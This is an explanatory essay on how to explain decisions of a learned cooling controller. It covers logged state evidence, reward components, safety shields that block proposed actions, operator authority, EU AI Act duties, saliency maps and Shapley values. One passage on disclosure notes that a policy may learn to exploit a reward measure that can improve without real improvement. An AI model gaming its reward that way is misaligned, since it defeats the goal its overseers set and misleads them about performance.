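# Explaining an adaptive decision policy: state evidence, reward components, safety interventions and operator authority

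## What a policy explanation has to account for

An adaptive decision policy is a rule, learned from experience, by which a system chooses what to do next. The rule may go on changing while the system runs. Researchers have tried such policies on traffic signals, cranes, power grids in an emergency, and the heating and ventilation of buildings (Saulières, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Explaining a decision means telling a person accurately why the system did what it did. This is hard partly because the rule often sits inside a neural network that nobody can read directly, and partly because the system may not do what the policy chose. A safety mechanism can block the policy's choice, and an operator may be able to change it or switch the system off.

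### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, improves by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state, the quantities that describe its situation, and takes one of the available actions. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that scores the result. A Markov decision process describes such a problem formally. It lists the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state, and the reward function, which assigns the rewards. Developers write the reward function, and *Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Feit, Metzger and Pohl, 2022) points to it as a place where human error can still enter a system that learns the rest for itself.

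A policy maps each state to an action. Learning aims at a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, and an action that scores well at once may do badly later. Many systems therefore learn an estimate of what each action is worth in the long run. This is the action value, written Q. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual definition, which in slightly simplified notation is:

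Q(s, a) = E[ rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + … | sₜ = s, aₜ = a ]

Here the system takes action a in state s at time t and follows its policy from then on. E is the average over the ways events may unfold. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a penalty ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same penalty now. A value-based system estimates Q for every available action and, once training has settled, takes the action with the highest estimate. Policy-based systems adjust the policy directly, and some keep no estimate of Q that a later explanation could use.

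Early systems typically kept their action values in a table, where an engineer could look up the entry for a given state and action. Feit and colleagues point out that a table needs a finite list of states, and that the system cannot apply experience from one state to a neighbouring one. Neural networks handle both problems, which matters for a quantity like temperature that varies continuously. However, what the system learns is then stored in the network's parameters, which a person cannot practically relate to any single decision.

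### What makes a system adaptive

Feit and colleagues use "self-adaptive" for a system that can modify its own structure and behaviour at run time, in response to what it perceives of its environment, itself and its requirements. A thermostat with a fixed set point, by contrast, reacts to its surroundings, but its rule for reacting stays the same. Engineers build self-adaptive systems because they cannot foresee every situation at design time. They may know that switching on more features will slow an application down, but not by how much. One of the paper's examples is a web application that can add cloud servers when visitors surge. Extra servers cost money, but having too few makes users wait, and the right trade-off depends on conditions that nobody could measure before launch.

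The standard model of such a system is a loop of four activities that share a store of knowledge. The system monitors itself and its environment, analyses the data to decide whether anything needs to change, plans the change, and executes it. When engineers write the rules by hand, they can see which condition in the analysis step triggers a change and which condition in the planning step selects the change to make.

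In Feit and colleagues' version of the loop, a learned policy replaces the knowledge store, and action selection replaces both analysis and planning. Monitoring still supplies the state, and execution still carries out the action or leaves the system as it is. The system no longer records a diagnosis ("load is rising, more capacity needed") before it picks a remedy, so anyone who wants the diagnosis has to reconstruct it.

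The paper mainly concerns online reinforcement learning, in which the system keeps learning during live operation. After each executed action, the system computes a reward from actual monitoring data and uses it to update the policy. The same readings can therefore lead to a different action on Friday than on Monday.

### From a sensor reading to an executed action

At each step in the basic formalism, the agent observes a state, chooses one action according to its policy, and executes that action (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). The loop in Feit and colleagues also goes directly from selection to execution. This is a fair description of a game-playing program, but in a machine with a safety system and a control room, either one can change the action between selection and execution.

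In this invented example, a controller regulates the cooling of a server hall and can lower, hold or raise it. At 14:00 the air entering the servers is at 25.4 °C, and the computing load is 820 kW and rising. The reward has components for energy, temperature and equipment wear. The policy proposes "lower", but a shield, a mechanism outside the policy that permits or blocks actions according to a safety rule, blocks it. The controller executes "hold", and the operator on shift does not respond.

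| Stage | What happens at this stage | Constructed example, 14:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Sensors and meters supply the state | Inlet air 25.4 °C; load 820 kW and rising |
| Proposal | The policy maps the state to an action | "Lower" |
| Safety check | The shield permits or blocks the action | Blocks "lower" |
| Operator decision | A person may approve, change or stop the action, within set limits | No response |
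| Execution | The equipment carries out an action | "Hold" |

Suppose the hall's manager asks at 14:05 why the cooling has not changed. A tool that explains only the policy will take the 14:00 readings and return the reasons for "lower", perhaps a saving of energy. Those reasons may be accurate, but they concern an action that never took place. Giving the tool the executed action instead is worse, because it will list reasons for "hold", which the policy did not choose, and nothing in the output will reveal the mistake. Milani and colleagues warn of a related fault in natural-language explanations, where plausible but invalid after-the-fact rationalisations can increase people's unfounded trust in an agent.

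A log entry of "hold" can have several causes. The policy may have proposed holding, a shield may have blocked a different action, an operator may have vetoed one, or a valve may have stuck. To prevent a repetition, a manager would need to retrain the policy in the first case, review the safety rule in the second and call a technician in the last. The executed action alone is not enough to distinguish these cases, so the record has to include the proposed action and the executed action separately, along with whatever happened between them.

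An explanation also needs to account for whether the safety check comes before or after the policy chooses an action. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the shield lists all the safe actions at each step and the agent selects from that list. If the constructed controller had worked this way, the policy would have picked "hold" from a list without "lower" on it, and there would have been no blocked proposal. In a log of choices, the policy would seem to prefer "hold", and only the stored list would show the restriction. In the constructed controller, the policy makes its proposal before the check, which makes the intervention easier to see.

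A correct statement that the shield blocked "lower" still doesn't explain why. Shields are commonly large lookup tables of permitted actions, and Rieder and colleagues find them almost as difficult to understand as the learned policy, since a table doesn't show why an action counts as unsafe. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on the safety, fairness and accountability of autonomous systems, likewise describes the shield as "a sort of black box" to the user. Adding a shield to an opaque policy can make the installation safer, but it also adds a second component that needs explaining.

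An operator may not respond because they agree, are away, never received the alert, or have no authority to intervene. Recording "no response" as "operator approved" therefore attributes a decision to someone who may not have made one.

A system that is still learning can also learn from the wrong action. The reward after 14:00 results from "hold". If the software stores "lower" as the action taken and credits the reward to it, the policy will learn from an event that did not happen, and explanations of later decisions will rest on that error. Whether this happens depends on how the software is implemented, which a log of rewards would not show.

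### One decision and overall behaviour

An explanation of the controller can be local or global. A local explanation covers one choice, such as the proposal at 14:00. A global explanation describes the whole policy, for instance by stating the conditions in which it tends to lower the cooling. Neither can replace the other, because a true generalisation about mild afternoons may not apply to this afternoon, and the reasons for one proposal are a poor guide to what the controller will do at midnight.

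The two jobs also rely on different evidence. Researchers often produce a global explanation by training a surrogate, a simpler model such as a small decision tree, to imitate the network's choices. Milani and colleagues note that such an explanation describes the surrogate rather than the original policy, and that a surrogate trained on example runs may fail in situations those runs did not include.

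For a system with a shield, what a tree describes also depends on the examples it is trained to imitate. A tree trained on the policy's proposals describes the policy, while one trained on executed actions describes the combined behavior of the policy, the shield and the operators. The second tree will make it look as though the policy learned to avoid actions that the shield actually blocked. An insurer might reasonably want the combined description, but an engineer who relied on it while loosening the safety rule could wrongly expect the policy to keep avoiding those actions.

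An explanation also has to cover the sequence of actions, a level between the single choice and the whole policy. Baier, Keane and colleagues argue in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that methods built for one-off decisions, such as classifying an image, miss what is distinctive about sequential ones. Feature attribution, which scores how much each input influenced an output, may show that the temperature reading drove a proposal, but not how the action serves the long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences. For example, "Lower" at 14:00 might make sense only as the first step in a pattern that raises the cooling again an hour later, and an explanation confined to 14:00 would make it look reckless.

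### How surveys divide the field

Explainable reinforcement learning has no agreed taxonomy, and successive surveys have divided it differently. Using a representative sample of 49 papers, Milani and colleagues sort methods by the part of the agent they explain. Feature importance methods explain the immediate context of a single action. A second category explains which training experiences, or which components of the Markov decision process, such as the reward, led to the present behaviour. Policy-level methods describe long-term behaviour.

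Qing and colleagues object that these categories overlap. For example, a policy written as a readable program belongs under feature importance but also explains long-term goals. They instead sort methods by the component explained: the agent's model, the reward, the state, or the task with its subtasks. They add that methods typically make only one of these understandable, because explaining the whole process at once is too complex. For the 14:00 decision, a method for the reward and a method for the state would each give a partial explanation, and someone would still have to combine them.

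Saulières reviews more than 250 papers, asking first what each method explains and then how. A method can explain the policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action, and he counts 175 works on policies, 89 on actions and only 11 on sequences. He suspects that the field inherited this imbalance from research on classifiers, where an explanation covers either one output or the whole model. Baier and colleagues take a more general view that also covers planning and robotics. They name three things to explain: the decision sequence with the factors behind it, the algorithm, and the environment as the agent's model represents it.

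None of these schemes has a category for safety interventions or operator authority. In Saulières's survey, the nearest cases appear under other headings. One is a readable program that imitates a neural network and takes over when the network picks an action that may lead to an unsafe region. He classes it as an interpretable policy. Another is the "lazy" Markov decision process, in which a default policy runs and the agent learns when to replace its choice. This design separates the default policy's choices from the agent's, but Saulières includes the work because it makes the agent's behaviour easier to follow. He also mentions, in one sentence, a system that provides explanations to its human supervisor.

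Qing and colleagues complain that earlier surveys neglect human participation, by which they mean knowledge that people contribute to training, such as rules of thumb encoded in fuzzy logic or spoken-style commands converted into rewards. This does not include an operator's veto at 14:00.

Baier and colleagues come closest. They list human inputs among the factors that an explanation of a decision sequence may need to address, and they treat the separation between deciding and executing as a core characteristic of many such problems. They see an open question in how to account for events that the system's own model did not capture. A block by an external shield could well be such an event if the policy was trained without the shield.

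This gap is partly due to scope. The surveys classify methods for explaining learned agents, which excludes shields and shift supervisors, so the omission is weak evidence about what other fields have done. Work on explaining shields has begun. Rieder and colleagues observe that existing methods focus mainly on why an agent's decisions maximise expected reward, and they present theirs as, to their knowledge, the first framework to combine explainability with formal safety guarantees for reinforcement learning. It explains why the shield permits or forbids an action, but not why the policy prefers one permitted action to another. The surveys offer no ready method for explaining the operator's part in the 14:00 decision, so that explanation has to draw on shift rosters, alarm logs and the written limits of the role.

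## Deciding who the explanation is for and what it must answer

It is better to write the requirement before picking an explanation method: who will read the explanation, what they will ask, how long they have, and what they will do with the answer. Otherwise, the team can end up with a good explanation that doesn't answer the reader's question. For the 14:00 decision in the constructed example, a feature-attribution tool might show that the inlet temperature mattered most to the proposal, but an operator deciding whether to step in can't use that.

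Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, point out that people's understanding of a model depends strongly on their prior knowledge, experience and limitations. Their example is a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. A person can read a single tree, but not a large forest. A supplier's claim that a controller is "explainable" therefore means little unless the supplier says who should be able to understand it.

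### Four readers

A developer debugging the controller wants to know whether the policy proposed "lower" for the intended reason. According to Metzger and colleagues, nobody can deduce how an agent of realistic complexity makes decisions just by observing its states, actions and rewards. The reward function is also a likely source of the fault, because it often has to balance conflicting goals, and one that follows reality too closely can slow learning. The developer has hours or days and can rerun the decision. They need to see the separate reward components, because the total doesn't show when the energy term outweighs the temperature term.

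The operator on shift may have only seconds to work out whether they need to act and whether they are allowed to. They first need to know which actions they are authorized to take now and how long they have to take them. They then need to know whether the shield has already changed the policy's action, because otherwise they may try to correct something the shield has dealt with. The policy's reasons can usually wait. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency likewise separates explanations for use during operation from those for developers and investigators.

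An investigator working after an incident has weeks or months and needs all four kinds of information, but an unlogged safety intervention is especially hard to recover. The building may keep its own temperature archive, and a roster shows who was on duty. But if nobody logged the shield's block, the equipment's records show only "hold". Rerunning stored copies of the policy and the shield would show what should have happened, but the investigator also has to rule out a shield malfunction on the day.

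The person affected might be a hosting customer whose servers slowed down that afternoon. They want to know which facts the decision was based on, whether those facts were right, and who is responsible for the decision. They may have days or weeks to examine the explanation, sometimes with a deadline for complaints. They need state evidence because they can check it, for example by comparing the recorded inlet temperature with readings from their own machines, while they have no comparable way to check an action value.

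| Reader | Question about the 14:00 decision | Time available | Indispensable information | Use of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Did the policy propose "lower" for the reason we intended? | Hours to days | Reward components | Correct the reward or the training |
| Operator | Do I need to act, and may I? | Seconds | Operator authority | Intervene or leave the system alone |
| Investigator | What changed "lower" into "hold", and did it work properly? | Weeks to months | Safety interventions, then the other three kinds | Find the cause and prevent a repetition |
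| Affected person | What did the decision rest on, and was it correct? | Days to weeks | State evidence | Accept the decision or contest it |

The times are planning assumptions, and a real requirement would use figures for the installation instead. The same person may also need different explanations at different times. The operator on shift at 14:00 may be a witness at an inquiry a month later, and will then need an explanation that would have been useless during the shift.

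### Why this and not that?

Answering any question in the table also requires knowing what the reader expected instead. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed research on how people explain things to one another. He concludes that people ask only for contrastive explanations, and that complete ones impose too great a cognitive burden. *Explainable AI* (2017) gives the general form of the question as "Why P rather than Q?" P is what happened, called the fact, and Q is what the questioner expected, called the foil. People often leave the foil unspoken.

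Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) gives two reasons to take contrastive questions seriously. People ask them when an event surprises them, so the foil, the outcome they expected instead, shows where their understanding went wrong. The answer is also shorter, because it only has to cover what differs between the two cases, a rule that the philosopher Peter Lipton called the Difference Condition. Suppose someone asks why a program labelled a bird as one species and not as a magpie. A good answer mentions the magpie's white colouring and larger wingspan, and leaves out the beak, feathers, wings and feet that both birds have.

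For a system with a shield and an operator, the foil also determines which kind of information the answer needs. The manager's question at 14:05, why the cooling had not changed, could mean several things:

- Why did the equipment hold the cooling rather than lower it? The shield's intervention answers this.
- Why did it hold rather than raise? This needs the policy's preference for "lower" over "raise", and the rule by which the controller replaced a blocked action with "hold".
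- Why did nobody raise it by hand? Here the answer lies in the operator's authority and in whether the alert arrived.

A tool that lacks the foil has to guess it. It might compare the proposal with the action with the second-highest action value, which is easy to compute but may not be what the reader had in mind. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) argues that the foil should present the decision-maker's own reasoning, so that the explanation addresses the gap in that reasoning. An operator console could simply let the operator select the action they expected.

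The same paper warns that researchers often confuse contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones. A contrastive explanation clarifies the difference between two outcomes. A counterfactual one finds a small change to the input that would have produced a different outcome, such as a lower inlet temperature at which the shield would have permitted "lower". The distinction blurs when only two outcomes are possible, but the constructed controller has three actions, so a requirement should state which type is needed. Two full explanations side by side, one for "lower" and one for "hold", satisfy neither. As *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* points out, the reader would still have to find the differences.

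According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that causal explanations are inevitably contrastive and thinks traditional theories could handle the contrast even if they are. The paper still considers the contrastive approach worth pursuing, since explaining one particular event is simpler than explaining a whole model. A written requirement benefits from naming the foil whichever theory is right.

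A more practical problem is that a contrastive answer leaves out whatever the two cases share. If the inlet sensor reads two degrees too low, the policy evaluates both "lower" and "hold" using the same false reading, and an explanation of the difference between them may never mention the sensor. An operator can accept this omission for a few seconds, provided that something else monitors the sensors, but an investigator must also examine the shared causes.

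### Sound, complete and short enough to read

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Todd Kulesza and colleagues describe how to explain a learning system to the people who correct it. An explanation should be sound, meaning that everything in it is true of the system, and complete, meaning that it covers the whole system, but it should not overwhelm the reader. An explanation loses fidelity if it is unsound or incomplete, and a sound explanation can still omit the part that mattered.

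It is hard for an explanation to be both complete and brief. The constructed controller has three reward components and three actions, so a full account of the proposal contains nine component values even before it covers the sensors, the shield's rule or the operator's role, which is too much to read in a few seconds. The shorter explanation "cooling held because the hall is warm" is plausible but sacrifices soundness, because the policy proposed "lower".

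Leaving facts out of an explanation is safer when the reader's question determines which ones. "The policy proposed 'lower' to save energy" could be a sound and adequate answer for the developer. A manager who asked why the cooling had not changed would take the same sentence as a sign that the equipment had failed to respond. A workable test is whether adding the omitted fact would change the reader's answer to their own question. If it would, the explanation has to include it, even on a small screen. The stored decision record can then be required to be complete, with each reader receiving part of it.

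### What EU law asks for

The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems most heavily. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it. All five provisions relevant here apply only to high-risk systems, so the owner of the server hall first has to find out whether the controller is high-risk.

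A system can qualify as high-risk through Annex III, a list of uses that includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure. In its draft examples, the European Commission treats a fire alarm control system in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but not a system that predicts network load. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), reads the drafts as excluding systems that only optimise performance, efficiency or cost. It adds that the deployer must be a designated "critical entity" under a separate directive. On this reading, the constructed policy is probably not high-risk, especially as a separate shield handles safety. The shield is more likely to qualify, if it counts as an AI system at all.

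This conclusion is provisional because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The drafts also predate the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, which amended the Act in July. The Omnibus excludes systems used solely for performance optimisation from the safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. An overheating hall mainly threatens property, which is included in the new definition of a safety component but not in that exception.

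*Article 12* serves the investigator by requiring high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring after the sale, and to the deployer's own monitoring. The article prescribes minimum log contents, such as the times of use and the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification. Other providers have to work out which events are relevant. A blocked proposal seems relevant, but this is an inference because the article does not mention proposed actions or shields.

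Article 13 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's limitations, the measures for human oversight and, "where applicable", the system's capabilities for providing information relevant to explaining its output. The qualifier "where applicable" makes it hard to read Article 13 as a duty to build an explanation tool.

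Article 14 concerns the operator. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article sets no response time and doesn't require a reason for each decision. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Someone must therefore have the authority to intervene, but neither article requires a record of who had it at any given time, though a deployer who wants to prove compliance would be wise to keep one.

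Under Article 86, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the deployer owes the person affected "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Critical infrastructure is an explicit exception, so the hosting customer would have no claim under Article 86 even if the cooling controller were high-risk.

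Commentators go further than this text. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge a decision effectively. The law firm Steptoe says in *EU AI Act Decoded* that it should give people a basis for exercising their rights. A recital supports this, but recitals are introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation and create no duties. A commentary from AlgoSoc questions what Article 86 adds if the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already contains a right to explanation, but concludes that the new right can still be useful. None of this establishes a right to see reward components or a counterfactual.

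The Omnibus left the wording of all five articles unchanged but postponed four of them. Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were late.

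It is harder to say whether Article 86 already applies. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places it in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general application date was 2 August 2026. Taken alone, the right already applies, but it depends on a high-risk classification whose rules don't apply until December 2027. McCann FitzGerald also reads the transitional rule as keeping Annex III systems already in use before that date outside the Act, unless their design changes significantly or public authorities use them. If someone invokes Article 86 in 2026, the deployer is likely to dispute it. It is also unclear from the transitional rule whether an adaptive policy's own learning counts as a change in design.

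The Omnibus moves machinery, including controllers built into it, out of the AI Act's direct requirements. It requires the Commission to write equivalent ones into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The articles they must reflect include 12 to 14 but not 26, which contains the rules on who supervises a system. A crane with a learned policy could therefore come with logs and oversight functions but not be subject to those supervision rules.

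### How much each reader may see

There are reasons to disclose less than the full record. An attacker who knew the exact limit at which the shield blocks an action, and the sensor it relies on, would know which reading to falsify. The reward weights and the trained network may be the supplier's most valuable trade secrets. People can also game a reward they understand. If the temperature component uses only a few inlet sensors, a contractor whose payment depends on the score could keep those spots cool and let the rest of the hall warm up.

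The gaming argument for secrecy applies only where a measure can improve without any improvement in what it is meant to track. Secrecy leaves that flaw in place, and the policy itself may learn to exploit it. Adding sensors would be a better remedy. The security and trade-secret arguments are harder to answer, but they only support withholding particular details from particular people. An investigator bound by confidentiality, for example, can see the shield's limit without publishing it.

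EU law already varies access in this way. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can order operators under its supervision to give it access to their systems and explain them. A company under investigation may read the Office's file, on negotiated terms that protect other parties' business secrets. The Office's powers would hardly apply to a cooling controller, since they mainly concern systems built on a provider's own general-purpose model and very large online platforms. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain the documentation their mandate requires through market surveillance authorities. In a 2025 GDPR case about an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice similarly ruled that a company relying on trade secrets must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing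 interests.

For the 14:00 decision, the hosting customer could receive the temperature reading, the fact that a safety rule prevented a reduction in cooling, and the name of someone who can review the case. The exact limit and the reward weights could stay with the investigator and the developer. The customer's explanation would then be less precise but still true. "The controller decided to hold the cooling" would fail that standard because it omits the safety rule's role. Someone independent of the supplier also needs access to the full record to check the customer's version against it. The written requirement should state what harm disclosing each withheld item would cause, because a blanket label of "commercially sensitive" could also hide a safety rule that failed.

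## Showing which state evidence the decision rested on

Even if the hosting customer's own readings match the recorded inlet temperature, the customer still doesn't know whether the policy received that number or whether it affected the proposal. An account of the state evidence has to separate what the sensors reported, what the policy received after software processed those reports, and what influenced its choice. Good logging establishes the first two, but finding out what influenced the choice requires analyzing the policy itself. The methods for doing this measure slightly different things.

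### From the sensor to the policy

Software usually changes a reading before the policy gets it. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games from the screen. Their software converted each frame to greyscale, halved its resolution, cropped it to 80 by 80 pixels and rescaled the brightness. The agents never received the colours a viewer sees, so an explanation that mentions a red ghost describes the screen rather than the agent's input.

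In a server hall, the processing is more likely to be filtering and imputation. A filter smooths readings, for example by averaging the last five minutes, so that one noisy value doesn't trigger an action. Imputation fills a gap with a substitute, such as the last value that arrived. Both are reasonable, but a five-minute average lags behind a fast-rising temperature. And if a sensor fails at 13:40 and the software keeps repeating its last value of 25.4 °C, the policy receives that value at 14:00 in the same form as a fresh measurement.

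Some software marks a missing value with a special code instead, which works only if the policy has learned what the code means. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) makes this point about experiments that deliberately hide an input, where an agent without suitable training has no reason to treat a placeholder as missing data. The same should apply when a sensor stops reporting in live operation. If the code for "missing" is −1, a policy that hasn't learned this could respond as if the hall were almost freezing and propose "lower".

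The explanation tool also has to prepare its inputs the same way as the live system. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) modified a bike-sharing simulator so that one function prepares the observations for both training and explanation. If the tool and the live system prepare inputs differently, say because one uses a filtered temperature and the other a raw one, the tool explains the policy's response to an input it never received.

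### What to log

| Item | What to store | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The reading as the sensor sent it, and the number the policy received | Blaming a sensor for an error in the filter |
| Source | The sensor or meter, or the calculation that produced the number | Treating an estimate as a measurement |
| Age | The time of measurement and the time of the decision | Treating a repeated reading as fresh |
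| Missing data | Which inputs were absent and what replaced them | Assuming that the policy had every reading |
| Uncertainty | The known error range and any quality warning | Relying on a difference smaller than the error |
| Belief state | The system's estimate of what it could not observe | Judging the decision by facts that emerged later |

A sensor's uncertainty is useful only if someone checks whether it affects the decision. If the inlet sensor is accurate to within half a degree, a reading of 25.4 °C means the true temperature could be anywhere from 24.9 to 25.9 °C. A developer can rerun the policy at both ends of that range. If the proposal changes, the temperature evidence for "lower" was weak, even if the system logged the reading accurately.

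The basic formalism assumes that the agent observes the whole state, but the constructed controller cannot measure the temperature inside every server or see a blocked air duct. Some systems handle this by maintaining a belief state, which assigns a probability to each situation they might be in, and updating it with each observation. Suppose the controller had put the probability of a blocked duct at 20% at 14:00. The record should keep that figure, because the controller will revise it as new readings arrive, and an investigator who recalculates it afterwards may include evidence that nobody had at the time.

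Other policies keep a memory inside the neural network, with no explicit probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents with a memory of 256 units, which let them use earlier frames to estimate, for instance, a ball's speed. The researchers shrank the memory values by 1% and measured how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, it changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. They call this result preliminary because the policy may simply be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. For a policy of this kind, the log has to include the memory values, because nobody can rerun the decision from the sensor readings alone.

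The constructed example has a smaller version of the problem, because a single meter reading can't show that the load is "rising". The log must include either the earlier readings or the calculated trend. The shield may also rely on sensors that the policy doesn't use, and its evidence belongs in a separate entry.

### Disturbing an input to see what changes

The most direct way to look for influence is to disturb part of the input and see whether the output changes. For images, the result is a saliency map, a picture that highlights the areas to which the output was sensitive. Greydanus and colleagues' method, perturbation saliency, works as follows:

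1. Take the frame at the moment of the decision and pick a point in it.
2. Blur a small area around the point. The blur is strongest at the centre and fades with distance, so the rest of the frame stays almost as it was.
3. Run the policy on the altered frame, leaving all earlier frames unchanged, and note its scores for the available actions.
4. Subtract these from the original scores, square the differences, add them up and halve the total.
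5. Repeat this for points five pixels apart and lay the results over the frame as a heat map.

In symbols, the saliency of a point is:

S = ½ Σₐ [ zₐ(original) − zₐ(blurred) ]²

Here zₐ is the network's score for action a before it converts the scores into probabilities. The researchers also applied the method to the agent's estimate of future reward, which gives a second map. They chose a blur because a grey square adds edges and colours that were not in the game, and the network may respond to those. A blur mostly makes an object's position less certain.

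For a controller with a few numerical inputs, one would replace a reading with a typical value instead of blurring it. The formula has the same limits either way. Squaring removes the direction of the effect, so a high score for inlet temperature doesn't show whether the reading favoured "lower" or counted against it. The formula also adds up the changes for all actions, including any that had no chance of being selected. It can even give a positive score when the disturbance raises every action's score equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

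Greydanus and colleagues tested the saliency method by giving agents a known piece of evidence to use. They trained the agents to copy an expert agent, with "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that encoded the move the expert would make. Control agents had the same training with random hint pixels. Both groups played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly distinguished them in all three games.

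They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. The share who correctly picked the control agent as more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1%. This is encouraging, but the group was small, whereas a later study of saliency had 124 participants. Everyone also saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement may have come from a second viewing.

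### Claims that saliency maps cannot support alone

In the hint-pixel experiment, the researchers knew the right answer in advance. People normally use saliency when they don't know the answer, which makes it easy to read too much into a map. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further or more direct experimental evidence. Some claims were impossible to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an experiment that could disprove this.

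In Breakout, players use a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and strong agents often break a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by reflecting the brick pattern so that the tunnel appeared on the opposite side, and the highlighting did not move with it. The result was similar when they also reflected the ball and paddle.

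This doesn't prove that the agent ignored tunnels, because it may have learned to aim at one on the side where it usually made them. Atrey and colleagues conclude only that the hypothesis fails for some tunnels. But the original saliency map was equally compatible with a general skill at aiming for tunnels, a habit limited to one side, and something unrelated to tunnels. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing them by changing the situation in the game. Blurring pixels changes only the image, often into one that the game could never produce.

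For the constructed controller, a map or score might suggest that the rising load weakened the policy's preference for "lower". If so, the policy would prefer "lower" by a wider margin when the load is steady. A developer can test this in a simulator by keeping the inlet at 25.4 °C and the load at 820 kW but removing the recent rise. The policy's response is informative because the hall could be in that state.

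### Dividing the credit between readings

Disturbing one input at a time can also miss evidence. If either of two readings is enough on its own to produce the proposal, disturbing just one changes nothing, so both appear irrelevant. Shapley values avoid this by considering every combination of inputs.

The method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's winnings. Beechey and colleagues illustrate it with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has two. Any two parties can form a majority and none can do so alone, so each gets a Shapley value of one third, despite the difference in size. To explain a decision, the readings take the place of the parties. The Shapley value of reading i is:

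φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every set C of readings that doesn't include reading i. |C| is the number of readings in C, and n is the total number of readings. The function v gives the result when only the readings in a set are known, so the second bracket is the difference made by also knowing reading i. The first bracket weights each difference so that the sum is the average difference over every order in which the readings could become known.

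In the constructed example, the result to explain is the margin, which is the action value of "lower" minus that of "hold". For simplicity, the example uses two readings, inlet temperature and computing load, and the load reading includes its trend.

| Readings known | Margin of "lower" over "hold" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Temperature only | +3 |
| Load only | −1 |
| Both | +1 |

If the temperature becomes known first, it moves the margin from 0 to +3. If the load is already known, the temperature moves the margin from −1 to +1, a change of +2, so its average effect is +2.5. The load changes the margin by −1 if it becomes known first and by −2 if it comes after the temperature, so its average effect is −1.5. The temperature therefore counted in favour of "lower" and the load against it, and their average effects add up to the final margin of +1.

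Shapley used four conditions to define a fair division. One is that the contributions add up to the full difference. Readings that make the same difference in every combination must get equal credit, and a reading that never makes a difference must get none. If two results are combined, their contributions must combine in the same way, so the temperature's contribution to the margin equals its contribution to the value of "lower" minus its contribution to the value of "hold". Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that meets all four conditions.

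The starting figure of 0 is the value of v when neither reading is known, which is the average margin over the situations the controller normally encounters. The contributions therefore show how 14:00 differed from a typical moment, and a hall with a different history would have a different starting figure.

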